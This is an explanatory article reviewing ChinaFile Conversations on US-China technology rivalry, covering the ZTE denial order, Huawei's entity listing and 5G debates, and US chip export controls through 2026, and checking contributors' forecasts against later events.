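# ChinaFile Conversations on US-China technology rivalry, Huawei and chip export controls

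## What are ChinaFile Conversations, and which US measures were they discussing?

ChinaFile is an English-language online magazine about China. The Asia Society, a non-profit organisation in New York, publishes it through its Center on U.S.-China Relations, according to the Asia Society's *ChinaFile* page. In the magazine's regular Conversations, the editors ask several China specialists about a question in the news and publish their short answers. More than a dozen of these questions since 2018 have concerned technology. The early ones followed American moves to cut off two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, from American parts, and later ones covered chips and artificial intelligence. Contributors often wrote within days or weeks of an event, and readers in December 2026 can check much of what they wrote against what followed.

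### How a Conversation works

ChinaFile sells no advertising and depends on grants and individual donations. Its contributors are journalists, scholars and other experts, some in China and some outside it. In a Conversation, the editors print a question followed by a short essay from each contributor. The magazine describes the Conversation as bringing them together "to discuss and, often, to argue over recent China news", and ChinaFile (2014) calls it a "real-time discussion", but this overstates how much the contributors argue.

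ChinaFile's *Does China Have a Jobs Problem?*, from 18 May 2018, is a typical example. The editors opened with a tweet in which President Donald Trump offered to help ZTE, a Chinese company crippled by a US ban on exporting parts to it, because "Too many jobs in China lost". They then asked what labour problems China had and how trade tensions might make them worse, and the discussion that followed was about wages and strikes.

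ChinaFile ran comments from four contributors who study Chinese labour. Geoffrey Crothall wrote that it was generally easy to find a job in China but not a decent one. He put migrant workers' average pay at 3,485 renminbi a month (about $550) and traced 538 of that year's 650 recorded strikes and protests to unpaid wages. Ivan Franceschini argued that Chinese law protects workers' individual rights fairly well but undermines their collective rights, and Mary Gallagher described the gap between city workers and rural migrants. Only Eli Friedman gave an opinion on the ZTE decision, calling Trump's comment "nothing more than a bargaining tactic", and none of the four said whether the ban was wise.

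Friedman also warned that US companies moving their sourcing out of China could push up unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with Crothall's view that jobs were easy to find. Neither responded to the other, and their comments seem to have been written with only the editors' question in view. Contributors to the other Conversations seldom respond to one another either. A few hundred words also leave little room for evidence, so contributors often make forecasts without giving the reasoning a reader would need to test them.

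ChinaFile's editors choose the contributors and often ask the same people. The site's listings name only the first few contributors to each Conversation, but Wendy Cutler still appears four times between February 2023 and September 2025, and Graham Webster appears at least three times on trade and technology between 2018 and 2022. If five contributors agree, that is poor evidence of what China specialists in general believed, and worse evidence of what engineers or chip executives believed.

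ChinaFile's technology listing includes other kinds of article besides Conversations. A Viewpoint is an opinion essay with one argument, usually by one or two authors. Features are longer pieces, many of them original reporting, such as the 2025 investigation of Chinese internet censorship that took Jessica Batke and Laura Edelson 18 months. In a Q&A, two people do talk to each other, as Samm Sacks and Mark Jia did about China's privacy laws. Some Conversations also have only two contributors, so the number of contributors doesn't reliably identify the format.

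### What each US measure blocks

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of the controls discussed here, under the Export Administration Regulations. To see how its tools differ, suppose a chipmaker in California has packed a crate of ordinary network chips, which normally need no licence, for a telecoms company in Shenzhen.

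The entity list is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. If the Shenzhen company is on it, the crate stays in California until the chipmaker gets a licence, which it probably won't. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that listed Huawei, requires a licence for every item subject to the regulations, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

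Sending the chips through another country does not avoid the licence requirement. American goods remain subject to the regulations wherever they are, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019). The regulations also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of controlled American content, and the direct products of some American technology. Another law firm, Davis Polk (2019), put the usual threshold for American content at 25 percent by value. A router from a Malaysian factory would therefore need a licence if controlled American chips made up a third of its value. If they made up a tenth, it generally would not need one unless the router was a direct product of the restricted technology.

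The listing mostly restricts supplying Huawei, not buying from it. Davis Polk noted that an American shop could still buy Huawei phones, though it would be wise to check that no one had supplied the goods to Huawei illegally.

A denial order is harsher. It bars a named company from receiving any item that US export rules cover. The order against ZTE, printed in the Federal Register (2018), also barred the company from applying for, obtaining or using an export licence. Nobody could finance ZTE's purchases of these items, or install, repair or test chips that had already been delivered to it in Shenzhen.

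The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It would get involved if the Shenzhen company tried to buy the chipmaker, but not over the crate. Davis Polk listed closer CFIUS scrutiny of Chinese investors in these years, including orders to sell what they had bought, among the signs of a harder American line.

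### ZTE: a seven-year ban that lasted 89 days

The US imposed the ban on ZTE because the company had lied about an earlier punishment. In March 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had broken US rules by shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea. It admitted 380 violations, agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, and accepted a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE follow the rules and tell the truth.

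ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees over the affair. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, the company admitted that letters of reprimand it had described in 2016 had gone out only after that request, and that all but one of the employees in question had received their full 2016 bonus. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, to run until 13 March 2025. It cited ZTE's false statements and record of evasion. Some commentators treat the ban as the start of a technology war, but BIS did not cite any finding about China's industrial policy or the safety of Chinese telecoms equipment.

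The ban still hurt ZTE. According to Zhao and Stanton (2018), in *SinoTech*, the company relied on American suppliers such as Qualcomm for as much as 30 percent of its components and had told BIS that a ban would "effectively destroy the Company". Kuhn (2018), in *Why the ZTE Case Is Causing Some in China to Think About Economic Relations with U.S.*, reported for American public radio that within a month ZTE had "basically ground to a halt" for lack of American microchips.

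On Sunday 13 May, President Trump tweeted that he was working with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. *Trump Watch* (Forthomme, 2018) quoted the tweet the same day. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who also writes for ChinaFile, told Kuhn that the president was intervening in "what should be a strictly legal matter".

A new settlement followed on 8 June. Under the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE would pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and spend ten years on probation. It would face a ten-year ban if it broke these terms. ZTE paid, and BIS lifted the existing ban on 13 July. The law firm Wiley noted in *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) that members of Congress from both parties still wanted the ban reinstated.

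Friedman had supposed in May that it was a bargain, and Davis Polk agreed a year later, citing Trump's readiness to use the order "as a bargaining chip to secure trade concessions". The official documents mention only money and compliance, so the evidence for a bargain is the tweet and the timing, both of which are fairly strong.

### Huawei: arrest, indictment, entity listing

The measures against Huawei, a larger maker of phones and network equipment, built up more slowly. In December 2018, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the eldest daughter of its founder. In January 2019 the US Justice Department announced indictments against the company. Of these, BIS later cited the New York case, which had 13 counts and, like the ZTE case, centred on Iran. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had knowingly caused American goods,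 technology and banking services to go to Iran without a licence, and had then obstructed investigators.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories to the entity list, effective 16 May 2019. It included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions, and it later added 46 more. The day before the listing took effect, Trump signed an executive order that let the Commerce Department block purchases of telecoms equipment from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary". The entity list, which restricts exports to listed companies, leaves purchases from them mostly unrestricted.

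Huawei was cut off less abruptly than ZTE. Goods already on their way to port on 16 May could continue, and a temporary licence from 20 May to 19 August let suppliers maintain existing networks and update phones already on sale. But getting off the entity list is hard. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it. With ZTE, the same Commerce official had signed the orders that imposed and ended the ban. In May 2019, Davis Polk could not tell whether the Huawei listing was another bargaining chip or permanent, and ChinaFile contributors were also guessing.

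### The Conversations and what prompted them

The dates and prompts below come from the listings of ChinaFile. The table omits Conversations that were only about TikTok and other apps.

| Date | Conversation | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2018 | Does China Have a Jobs Problem? | Trump's tweet about helping ZTE |
| 26 June 2018 | Should the U.S. Start a Trade War with China over Tech? | Apparent Treasury plans to restrict Chinese investment in US technology |
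| 30 July 2018 | China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost? | No single event; mass data collection by Chinese tech companies |
| 11 December 2018 | Is this the Beginning of a New Cold War? | Meng Wanzhou's arrest |
| 2 February 2019 | What Do the Huawei Indictments Mean for the Future of Global Tech? | The US indictments |
| 30 April 2019 | If the U.S. and China Make a Trade Deal, Then What? | A possible truce in the trade war |
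| 31 May 2019 | What Exactly Is the Story with China's Rare Earths? | A *People's Daily* warning about US dependence on Chinese rare earths |
| 18 October 2019 | The Future of Huawei in Europe | The EU's risk assessment of 5G networks |
| 18 November 2020 | How Can the U.S. Maintain Global Leadership in Science and Technology? | The coming change of US administration |
| 22 May 2021 | How Should the U.S. Respond to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy? | No single event; US worry about links between civilian and defence industry |
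| 22 March 2022 | Will China Set Global Tech Standards? | A European Commission strategy on standards |
| 28 February 2023 | U.S.-China Trade Stayed Robust in 2022. Will That Last? | Record goods trade of $690.6 billion |
| 16 June 2025 | Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'? | No single event; heavy Chinese investment in AI, quantum computing and biotech |
| 30 September 2025 | Chips and Soybeans | The TikTok "framework agreement" and unresolved trade disputes |
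| 12 June 2026 | Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance? | No single event; debate over AI rules in both countries |

The editors responded more readily to an arrest, a tweet and a set of indictments than to regulations. No Conversation in the listings is devoted to Huawei's addition to the US Entity List, although that disrupted the company's supplies far more than the indictments had. By September 2025, both countries were imposing restrictions. One of the disputes in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* was the Chinese internet regulator's instruction to companies not to buy chips from Nvidia, the American maker of AI processors.

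The largest gap in the Conversations' coverage is the US rule of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. ChinaFile's listings show no Conversation devoted to it. That autumn's Conversations dealt with China's economy, its zero-COVID policy and the protests against it, the death of the former leader Jiang Zemin, and Southeast Asia. ChinaFile published a Viewpoint on chip controls by Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher on 16 September, before the rule came out. Contributors' opinions on chip controls are therefore scattered through Conversations on other topics.

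ChinaFile has run at least two relevant Conversations since June 2026, both about Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September. The editors' introduction to *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described the one-year truce on export controls of 30 October 2025, under which China held back new controls on rare earths and Washington held back its Affiliates Rule. That rule extends entity-list restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, so BIS does not have to name each one as it did in 2019. Five days after the meeting, the introduction to *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reported that the two governments had launched a dialogue on artificial intelligence and left the technology competition unresolved.

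## Did contributors think that cutting off ZTE and Huawei would work?

Few contributors thought it would stop China from building its own technology. In the 2018 and 2019 Conversations, they mostly expected American pressure to hurt Chinese companies and to push Beijing harder towards self-reliance, its policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese. They were more supportive of keeping Huawei's equipment out of Western phone networks, but that is a separate measure from stopping American firms selling parts to Huawei, and a good argument for one may not support the other.

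### ZTE and the drive for Chinese chips

In June 2018, just after ZTE agreed to pay to have the ban lifted, ChinaFile's editors asked *Should the U.S. Start a Trade War with China over Tech?* They were asking mainly about the Treasury's apparent plans to limit Chinese investment, while Congress was also working on a bill to strengthen CFIUS reviews.

Jack Zhang, then at Princeton, opposed wider limits. He argued that China had grown rich mostly by following the rules of the world economy, and that its planners had produced overcapacity and debt in favoured sectors such as steel and coal. His more practical objection was that officials can't reliably tell which technologies are sensitive. He gave the example of imperial China, which guarded the secret of growing tea but ignored gunpowder, and suffered for it in the Opium Wars. A government could also take that example as a reason to guard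 more technologies. Zhang also thought special interests often capture industrial policy, and doubted that a stronger CFIUS would give better security reasons than it had over the recent failed takeovers of MoneyGram and Qualcomm.

The China Project's *Beyond Trumpism* (2018), a news summary from the following week, highlighted Zhang's warning that nothing would "vindicate Chinese techno-nationalists more" than America imitating their state planning.

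Graham Webster was the only one of the six contributors to discuss ZTE. He argued that the denial order gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips and to treat them as a matter of national security, because it showed that the United States could cut a Chinese company off from crucial parts and was willing to do so. He thought it hardly mattered whether the order was impartial law enforcement or a warning in a trade dispute. He described China's drive to make its own chips as decades old, with failures as well as successes, and expected American threats to leave Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced industries, largely unchanged.

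Webster preferred joining allies in legal action at the World Trade Organization, and security reviews that exclude economic competitiveness. Trump had just done nearly the opposite with ZTE.

### Managed interdependence

Another contributor wrote that the United States "can win only by sprinting ahead, not just building walls", and called for more basic research, better science education and a welcome for foreign talent. The contributor also supported some restrictions, citing a Chinese student at Duke University who later used sensitive research from there to support China's military. The contributor thought universities should screen partners for military ties but not reject students because of their nationality.

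Rush Doshi agreed that America should "run faster" but thought it would not be enough. China could take shortcuts through cyber-espionage, forced sharing of technology, state-backed purchases of Western companies and the return of researchers from abroad. If new discoveries reached China promptly, paying for more of them would bring little advantage. Doshi proposed "managed interdependence", which meant keeping technology ties with China while regularly adjusting those that carry risk. He set out three principles:

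- **Consultation:** officials should regularly ask companies and universities how to protect sensitive technology without choking research. The FBI had disbanded a board that did this with universities.
- **Institutionalization:** a permanent body, perhaps an office in the executive branch, should coordinate policy on investment, research and start-ups and revise it as conditions change.
- **Level-headedness:** officials should concentrate on sensitive sectors instead of suspecting every Chinese company, and critics should stop calling prudent limits "racist" or "McCarthyite".

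These principles cover how officials should decide, but not what they should restrict. Both supporters and opponents of the ZTE ban could accept them, which may be why the phrase has spread. In May 2026, Wang, the founder of a Chinese think tank, used it in *Henry Huiyao Wang on building mechanisms for managed interdependence* to describe what he wanted from Trump's visit to Beijing.

Contributors rarely answered one another, but Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group endorsed a version of Doshi's idea in the same Conversation. Triolo used the term "competitive entanglement" to mean that the two countries' technology industries compete while depending on each other for engineers, investment, research and sales. Microsoft and Google drew on Chinese software engineers. China imported more than $200 billion of chips a year, which helped Western chipmakers pay for their next products. Triolo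 thought people in Washington underrated what American companies would lose if governments separated these supply chains.

Contributors also disagreed about the facts. Doshi called Chinese technology theft and transfer "documented", while the economist Yukon Huang wrote that examples of forced transfer were "nearly impossible to document". Both could be right, since Doshi's list included hacking and company purchases. Huang also cited a survey in which 96 percent of American Chamber of Commerce respondents said China's enforcement of intellectual property rights had improved, though it could still have been poor.

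Six months later, after Meng Wanzhou's arrest, all seven contributors to ChinaFile's *Is this the Beginning of a New Cold War?* rejected or heavily qualified the Cold War comparison, most citing how closely trade tied the two economies. One considered American worries about sensitive technology justified but wrote that it was "simply not practical to entirely disentangle" the economies.

### Proof of spying, or a judgement of risk?

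In February 2019, when ChinaFile published *What Do the Huawei Indictments Mean for the Future of Global Tech?*, Washington was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. Adam Segal, who studies cybersecurity and China, explained the American argument that buyers must trust their 5G supplier because it has to update the network's software almost continuously. American officials said that nobody could trust a company on which the Chinese Communist Party could impose its political needs. Segal pointed out that they had offered no evidence of tampering or of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. He also said that their argument "leaves no room for compromise", since inspections cannot resolve an objection to where a company comes from.

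Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, worried that people were misreading the indictments. Many had cited them as the long-awaited proof that Huawei spied for Beijing, but Sacks wrote that they contained damning details of fraud and theft of trade secrets, and no evidence of espionage. She thought the distinction mattered because confrontation was so damaging. Decoupling, the deliberate separation of the two economies, would be costly, and the United States would also lose sight of what China was doing in artificial intelligence.

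Elsa Kania, who writes on Chinese military technology, accepted that there was no "smoking gun" but argued that governments didn't need one. A government choosing who builds its phone network has to estimate what the supplier might be made to do later, not prove past wrongdoing as a prosecutor would. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and Kania thought the Party had plenty of other ways to apply pressure. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said that the company would refuse improper requests. Kania thought this was laudable but possibly irrelevant, because Huawei probably couldn't refuse. Her main fear was sabotage during a crisis.

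I think Kania has the better argument on phone networks, but it applies to any Chinese supplier, as she acknowledged, so Huawei could do almost nothing to answer it, and the size of the risk depends heavily on a country's relations with Beijing. Her argument is also about what to buy, so it gives no obvious reason to stop Qualcomm selling phone chips to Huawei. When Washington did restrict such sales three months later, it relied on specific allegations about Iran. Sacks's insistence on evidence is more persuasive for chip sales.

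Elliott Zaagman, a writer on Chinese companies, took a position between them. He called the evidence of spying "shaky" and Trump's apparent readiness to trade Meng for concessions "at best an idiotic misstep". He still thought the campaign made sense, partly because Huawei was so opaque. It operated in 170 countries, yet its boards were made up entirely of Chinese nationals with at least 20 years at the company. That is a fair reason for distrust, though a much weaker one than a law requiring the company to help spies.

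Cobus van Staden, a South African researcher on China's role in Africa, expected Huawei to find a warm reception on the continent as rich countries shut it out. He reported that the company had built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Several South African commentators saw the American campaign as an attempt to win back market share from a cheaper rival. Van Staden did not think Africans were indifferent to surveillance, but Human Rights Watch had implicated both Western and Chinese firms in Ethiopian surveillance. Huawei was also rushing to pay for African networks, while neither Washington nor the American technology giants were.

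Anna Holzmann, a Europe-based analyst, said Europe had already bought too much Huawei equipment to exclude the company easily. Deutsche Telekom had warned that doing without Huawei could delay 5G by at least two years. Holzmann thought that governments that override commercial choices for security reasons should give European suppliers a real chance to develop alternatives, and that a ban could bring those suppliers new business.

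The European Union published its own assessment of 5G risks that October. It warned against suppliers from countries without "democratic checks and balances" but did not name China, and within days Germany declined to ban Huawei. Contributors to *The Future of Huawei in Europe*, which ChinaFile ran that month, understood the warning to be about China. Thorsten Benner blamed the German decision on Chancellor Angela Merkel's fear that Beijing would punish companies such as Volkswagen. Jan-Peter Kleinhans argued that technical checks could not meaningfully reduce the risk of the Party coercing a supplier, so the choice had to be political. Sacks, who also took part, now wrote that experts with the same information reached different conclusions because they viewed the Party differently, which is close to Kania's position. She expected Britain to keep using Huawei under supervision.

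### Could Huawei replace American parts?

The entity listing of May 2019 shifted the debate from buying from Huawei to selling to it. Later that month, two of the three contributors to ChinaFile's *What Are We Getting Wrong about the Trade War?* made forecasts that readers can now check.

Yu Zhou, a geographer who studies China's technology industry, thought everyone would lose. Asian and European firms built their products on technology from companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and Google. Huawei had no reason to leave that system while it could buy the best parts in the world, and cutting it off would give it one. In Zhou's worst case, China's 5G would slow down and Huawei "may or may not survive". But China would keep its engineers, experience and enormous market, and its companies would regroup around alternatives to American technology. The United States would then lose both the customers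 and its influence over what they built.

Another contributor thought the balance favoured Washington because the United States could adjust more easily than China. American importers could find other countries to make low- and medium-skilled goods, at some cost, but Huawei would find it "very difficult to replace key U.S. inputs such as chips". Exports to China were also worth less than 0.8 percent of American GDP, while China depended more than four times as heavily on sales to the United States.

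The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because one was mainly about how quickly Huawei could find substitutes, and Zhou's was about whether it would eventually find them.

### Huawei's record since the listing

Temporary licences and stockpiles kept Huawei supplied into 2020, when the US government extended its rules to foreign-made chips produced with American technology. That cut Huawei off from the most advanced chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The figures below come from *Backfire*, published in October 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

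| Huawei's share of | Before the controls took full effect | Low point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | Almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| World smartphone chipsets, through its design subsidiary HiSilicon | 16% (mid-2020) | Zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |
| Smartphone sales in China | 38% (2020) | About 5% (2021) | About 18% (April 2025) |
| World telecoms equipment | 29% (early 2018) | No collapse | 31% (2024) |

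The contributor who doubted that Huawei could replace American chips was right about phones for about three years. Some of the collapse in China came from Huawei's sale of its budget brand, Honor, in 2020, but American restrictions had badly damaged Honor too. Zhou was right about the longer run, since Huawei survived, went back to designing its own phone chips and put its own operating system, HarmonyOS, on more than a billion devices. It hardly lost ground in network equipment.

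ITIF concluded that the controls backfired and that Huawei is now more innovative than before, but its report also has some of the best evidence of lasting damage. Huawei's revenue grew 2.5 times between 2011 and 2020, or about 11 percent a year, then fell and has not fully recovered. If it had kept growing at even half that pace, revenue in 2024 would have been more than a fifth above the 2020 peak. Huawei also relies much more on China, which provided 71 percent of its revenue in 2024, up from 59 percent in 2019. ITIF says revenue from other countries fell 7 percent over those years, but this fits its other figures only if it is a yearly rate, which would mean a total fall of about 30 percent.

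Analysts partly disagree about how Huawei survived. ITIF gives much of the credit to the Chinese state, whose support included about $30 billion for chip plants. Lee-Makiyama and Baker, in *How Huawei Weathered the Storm*, put more weight on the company's stockpiling and its decision to reinvest earnings in research. There is good evidence for both explanations.

Huawei's early preparation also complicates Webster's argument that American threats drive Chinese self-reliance. Masashi Umehara, in *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions* (November 2025) for the British defence think tank RUSI, traced the company's policy of developing backup technology, or "spare tyres", to a failed attempt to sell itself to Motorola in 2003. According to ITIF, Huawei's research spending more than tripled between 2013 and 2020 and grew more slowly after the restrictions. The company began work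 on technology behind HarmonyOS years before it needed a replacement for Google's Android. The controls gave Huawei a reason to use what it had been building and made its Chinese suppliers far more valuable to it, but they did not start the effort. The timing of Huawei's stockpiling does fit Webster's argument. Its inventories of raw materials grew by more than 86 percent from 2017 to 2018, the year of the ZTE ban, although ITIF attributes the increase to American pressure more generally.

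Huawei claimed in August 2025 to have an ecosystem independent of American technology. But RUSI described a reported plan by Ren to work with 2,000 Chinese firms towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028, so Huawei presumably still buys a good deal abroad, even if not from the United States.

Huawei now buys from other countries some of what it used to buy from the United States, as Triolo had feared. It replaced chip-testing machines from the American company Teradyne with those of its Japanese competitor Advantest, which faced no equivalent ban. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, though such a large increase probably had other causes too. ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. It assumed that they received 15 percent of Huawei's operating costs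 and would have kept receiving about a third without the controls. The true total depends on licences that the government has not published. ITIF was also assessing its own forecast, since it had predicted in 2020 that the controls would hurt American exporters. I would trust the finding that American companies lost sales more than the specific figure.

Segal predicted that American security partners would mostly follow Washington and that developing countries often would not. That forecast has held up well. In September 2025, ITIF counted nine US allies that still had Huawei in their 5G networks and had no plan to remove it completely. Six more, including Germany, were phasing it out, and the other 22 had banned it or left it out. Outside China, 3.2 billion people lived in countries whose 5G relied on Huawei equipment. In a 2024 *Global Policy* article, Ryan and Burman likewise found that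 many countries were choosing Huawei's cheaper equipment and that the sanctions had not achieved what Washington intended.

Britain's decision to ban Huawei fits poorly with both Sacks's forecast and the view that cutting off Huawei's supplies achieved little. In July 2020, six months after allowing Huawei a limited role in 5G, the British government barred it from future networks and ordered operators to remove its existing 5G equipment by 2027. RUSI's *The UK’s New Way on Huawei* attributed the change more to the effect of American sanctions on Huawei's supplies than to any fundamental rethinking of technical security. The United States had failed to persuade Britain that Huawei was too risky to use at all, but its sanctions then made Huawei a less reliable supplier, which none of the contributors to these Conversations had predicted.

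## What did contributors say about chip export controls?

Contributors' complaints changed with American policy. In September 2022, two writers warned that Washington was about to restrict too much. Three years later, several contributors thought President Trump was conceding too much. One thought the Biden administration's controls had been careless from the start, and another warned against selling China one kind of memory chip.

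### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The Huawei listing had restricted exports to one company and its affiliates, but BIS's rule of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. It covered finished chips, the machines that make them and the people who help make them.

Developers train large AI models by running thousands of processors together for weeks. The rule required an export licence for processors that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's best products exceeded both limits. Without these chips, Chinese developers would have less computing power, so training the same model would take longer or cost more.

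Blocking finished chips would also have created a large market for Chinese ones, so the rule restricted equipment too. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including processors of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and newer (smaller numbers are newer). Only a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries make the most specialised machines, which can take decades to develop. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found restrictions on this equipment particularly durable for that reason.

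The machines also need engineers to install and maintain them. The rule required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping those factories make advanced chips, even if the work involved no American goods. The Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, noted that the rule also covered American components inside foreign products, which made it harder for China to order the same chips elsewhere.

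The aim was also new. *Export Control*, a commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had acknowledged that Washington had tried for at least 25 years to keep its adversaries one or two generations behind. Sullivan now wanted "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

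Contributors had debated the security case for such a rule in May 2021, when ChinaFile asked how America should respond to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of joining its civilian and defence industries. Emily Weinstein noted that the Commerce Department had used this policy to justify putting SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the entity list in December 2020. The best argument for restricting a whole country is probably that, if any civilian company might pass technology to the army, a list of military companies will always miss some.

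Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai accepted that American firms might unwittingly help China's military. But they wrote that only a limited proportion of Chinese high-tech companies were openly working with it, and that the first Trump administration had turned the policy into a "boogeyman". They wanted the United States to offer better market access to Chinese companies that stayed out of military work. Anja Manuel and Leo Carter supported "narrowly tailored" controls on technology with military uses and opposed blanket bans.

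The October 2022 rule covered a fairly narrow range of technology but a very broad range of buyers. Manuel and Carter might have accepted the limits on technology. But the rule did not offer the incentive Kania and Laskai described, because a Chinese company could not escape it by turning down military contracts.

### Four years of changes

Nvidia responded by slowing the data links on its chips to just under the limit, according to FPRI (2024), a Philadelphia think tank. In October 2023 Washington removed data-transfer speed from the test, so the chips with slower links needed licences too. It also restricted more equipment and extended licensing to more than 40 countries that might re-export chips to China, according to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*. Nvidia then designed three more chips for the Chinese market, including the H20.

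In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that advanced AI chips need, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The following month it issued the AI diffusion framework, which would have extended chip controls worldwide. The Trump administration cancelled the framework in May 2025, before it took full effect. A narrower rule, in place since November 2023, still requires companies headquartered in China to have a licence for advanced chips, even at their foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

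The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give Washington 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. Security, economic and legal experts reacted with disbelief, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025).

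On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would approve sales of the much more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the Treasury, according to the Sinica Podcast. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that from 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The bureau's rule required, among other conditions, a laboratory test of every shipment and a list of any remote users in China.

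A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing a chip. FPRI described this gap in the controls in 2024. Under the January 2026 rule, buyers of the newly eligible chips must screen their customers to keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely.

### A warning before the rule, and little comment after it

In July 2022, news broke that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips with tools meant for the 14-nanometre generation and older. The Commerce Department then told American equipment makers that it would widen its bans. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher argued that this was an overreaction in their ChinaFile Viewpoint of 16 September, *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating*. They wrote that SMIC's breakthrough "may very well be its last", noting that it had relied on old lithography machines, the tools that print circuits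 onto silicon, because existing controls already denied it the newest ones. Outsiders also did not know how many of the chips worked, or whether SMIC could make them in quantity.

They worried more about American companies. China was the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and the wider ban could affect an estimated 25 to 30 percent of sales at Applied Materials, a leading American supplier. Lower sales would probably mean less research. Unless allied governments imposed similar controls, foreign suppliers could make those sales instead, and China would still get its machines. Bresnick and Sher wanted a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the United States would agree with its allies on strict controls for the most advanced technology with military uses and trade normally in the rest.

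They cited China's missile and space programmes as evidence that it can do well when cut off. But they also wrote that, despite billions in subsidies, China controlled less than 1 percent of chip-design software and of chipmaking tools and materials, which suggests that controls on tools would hurt it. They recognised this tension, and thought chips had so far followed a different pattern from missiles.

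The October rule restricted much of the equipment they had wanted to leave unrestricted. Their forecast about SMIC was wrong, since by August 2025 the company was working with Huawei to make AI processors, according to Fortune (2025). The warning about foreign suppliers was more accurate, at least for a while. The Stimson Center reported that Chinese buyers rushed to import equipment before the controls took effect, and that the Dutch lithography company ASML's sales to China rose 64.8 percent in a year.

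Four days after the 7 October rule, contributors to ChinaFile's *On the Eve of the Party Congress, What’s Ahead for China’s Economy?* (2022) wrote mostly about property debt and zero-COVID. Taylor Loeb's only comment on technology was that Western countries seemed intent on hindering China's move into more advanced industries. Xiaohong Xu listed the risk of further limits on foreign technology among other economic problems. Their emphasis made sense for a question about the next few months, because a shortage of AI chips would take longer than a lockdown to affect growth.

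The February 2023 ChinaFile Conversation was about record trade in 2022, and chips came up as an exception. Craig Allen, who led the US-China Business Council, wrote that tensions had in some cases made American companies "the supplier of last resort in China". Bresnick and Sher had feared much the same thing. David Dollar called the conflict "more a tech war than a trade war" and noted that American imports of Chinese semiconductors or telecoms equipment fell by more than half between 2018 and 2021. That figure covers only imports and ends before the October rule, so it is evidence about tariffs and the measures against Huawei. Wendy Cutler listed semiconductors among the top American exports to China in 2022, but the new controls were in force for less than three months of that year, too short a time to judge them from its trade data.

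### Was Washington conceding too much?

By the time ChinaFile published *Chips and Soybeans* on 30 September 2025, Nvidia's H20 chip was back on sale and Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy it. One contributor saw "a lot of giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing", and expected China to press for still looser technology controls. Another complained that Trump had received "little to nothing in return" for a series of concessions, citing the H20 and his suggestion that he might allow the more advanced B30A. This contributor suspected that Beijing was putting pressure on Nvidia as a way to influence its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom Trump seemed to listen to.

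Another contributor pointed out that Trump had not yet lifted any of the controls that Biden imposed. He had cancelled the diffusion framework, which had not yet taken effect, and reversed his own April ban on the H20. But the critics were more premature than wrong, because the H200 decision that winter did loosen a Biden control.

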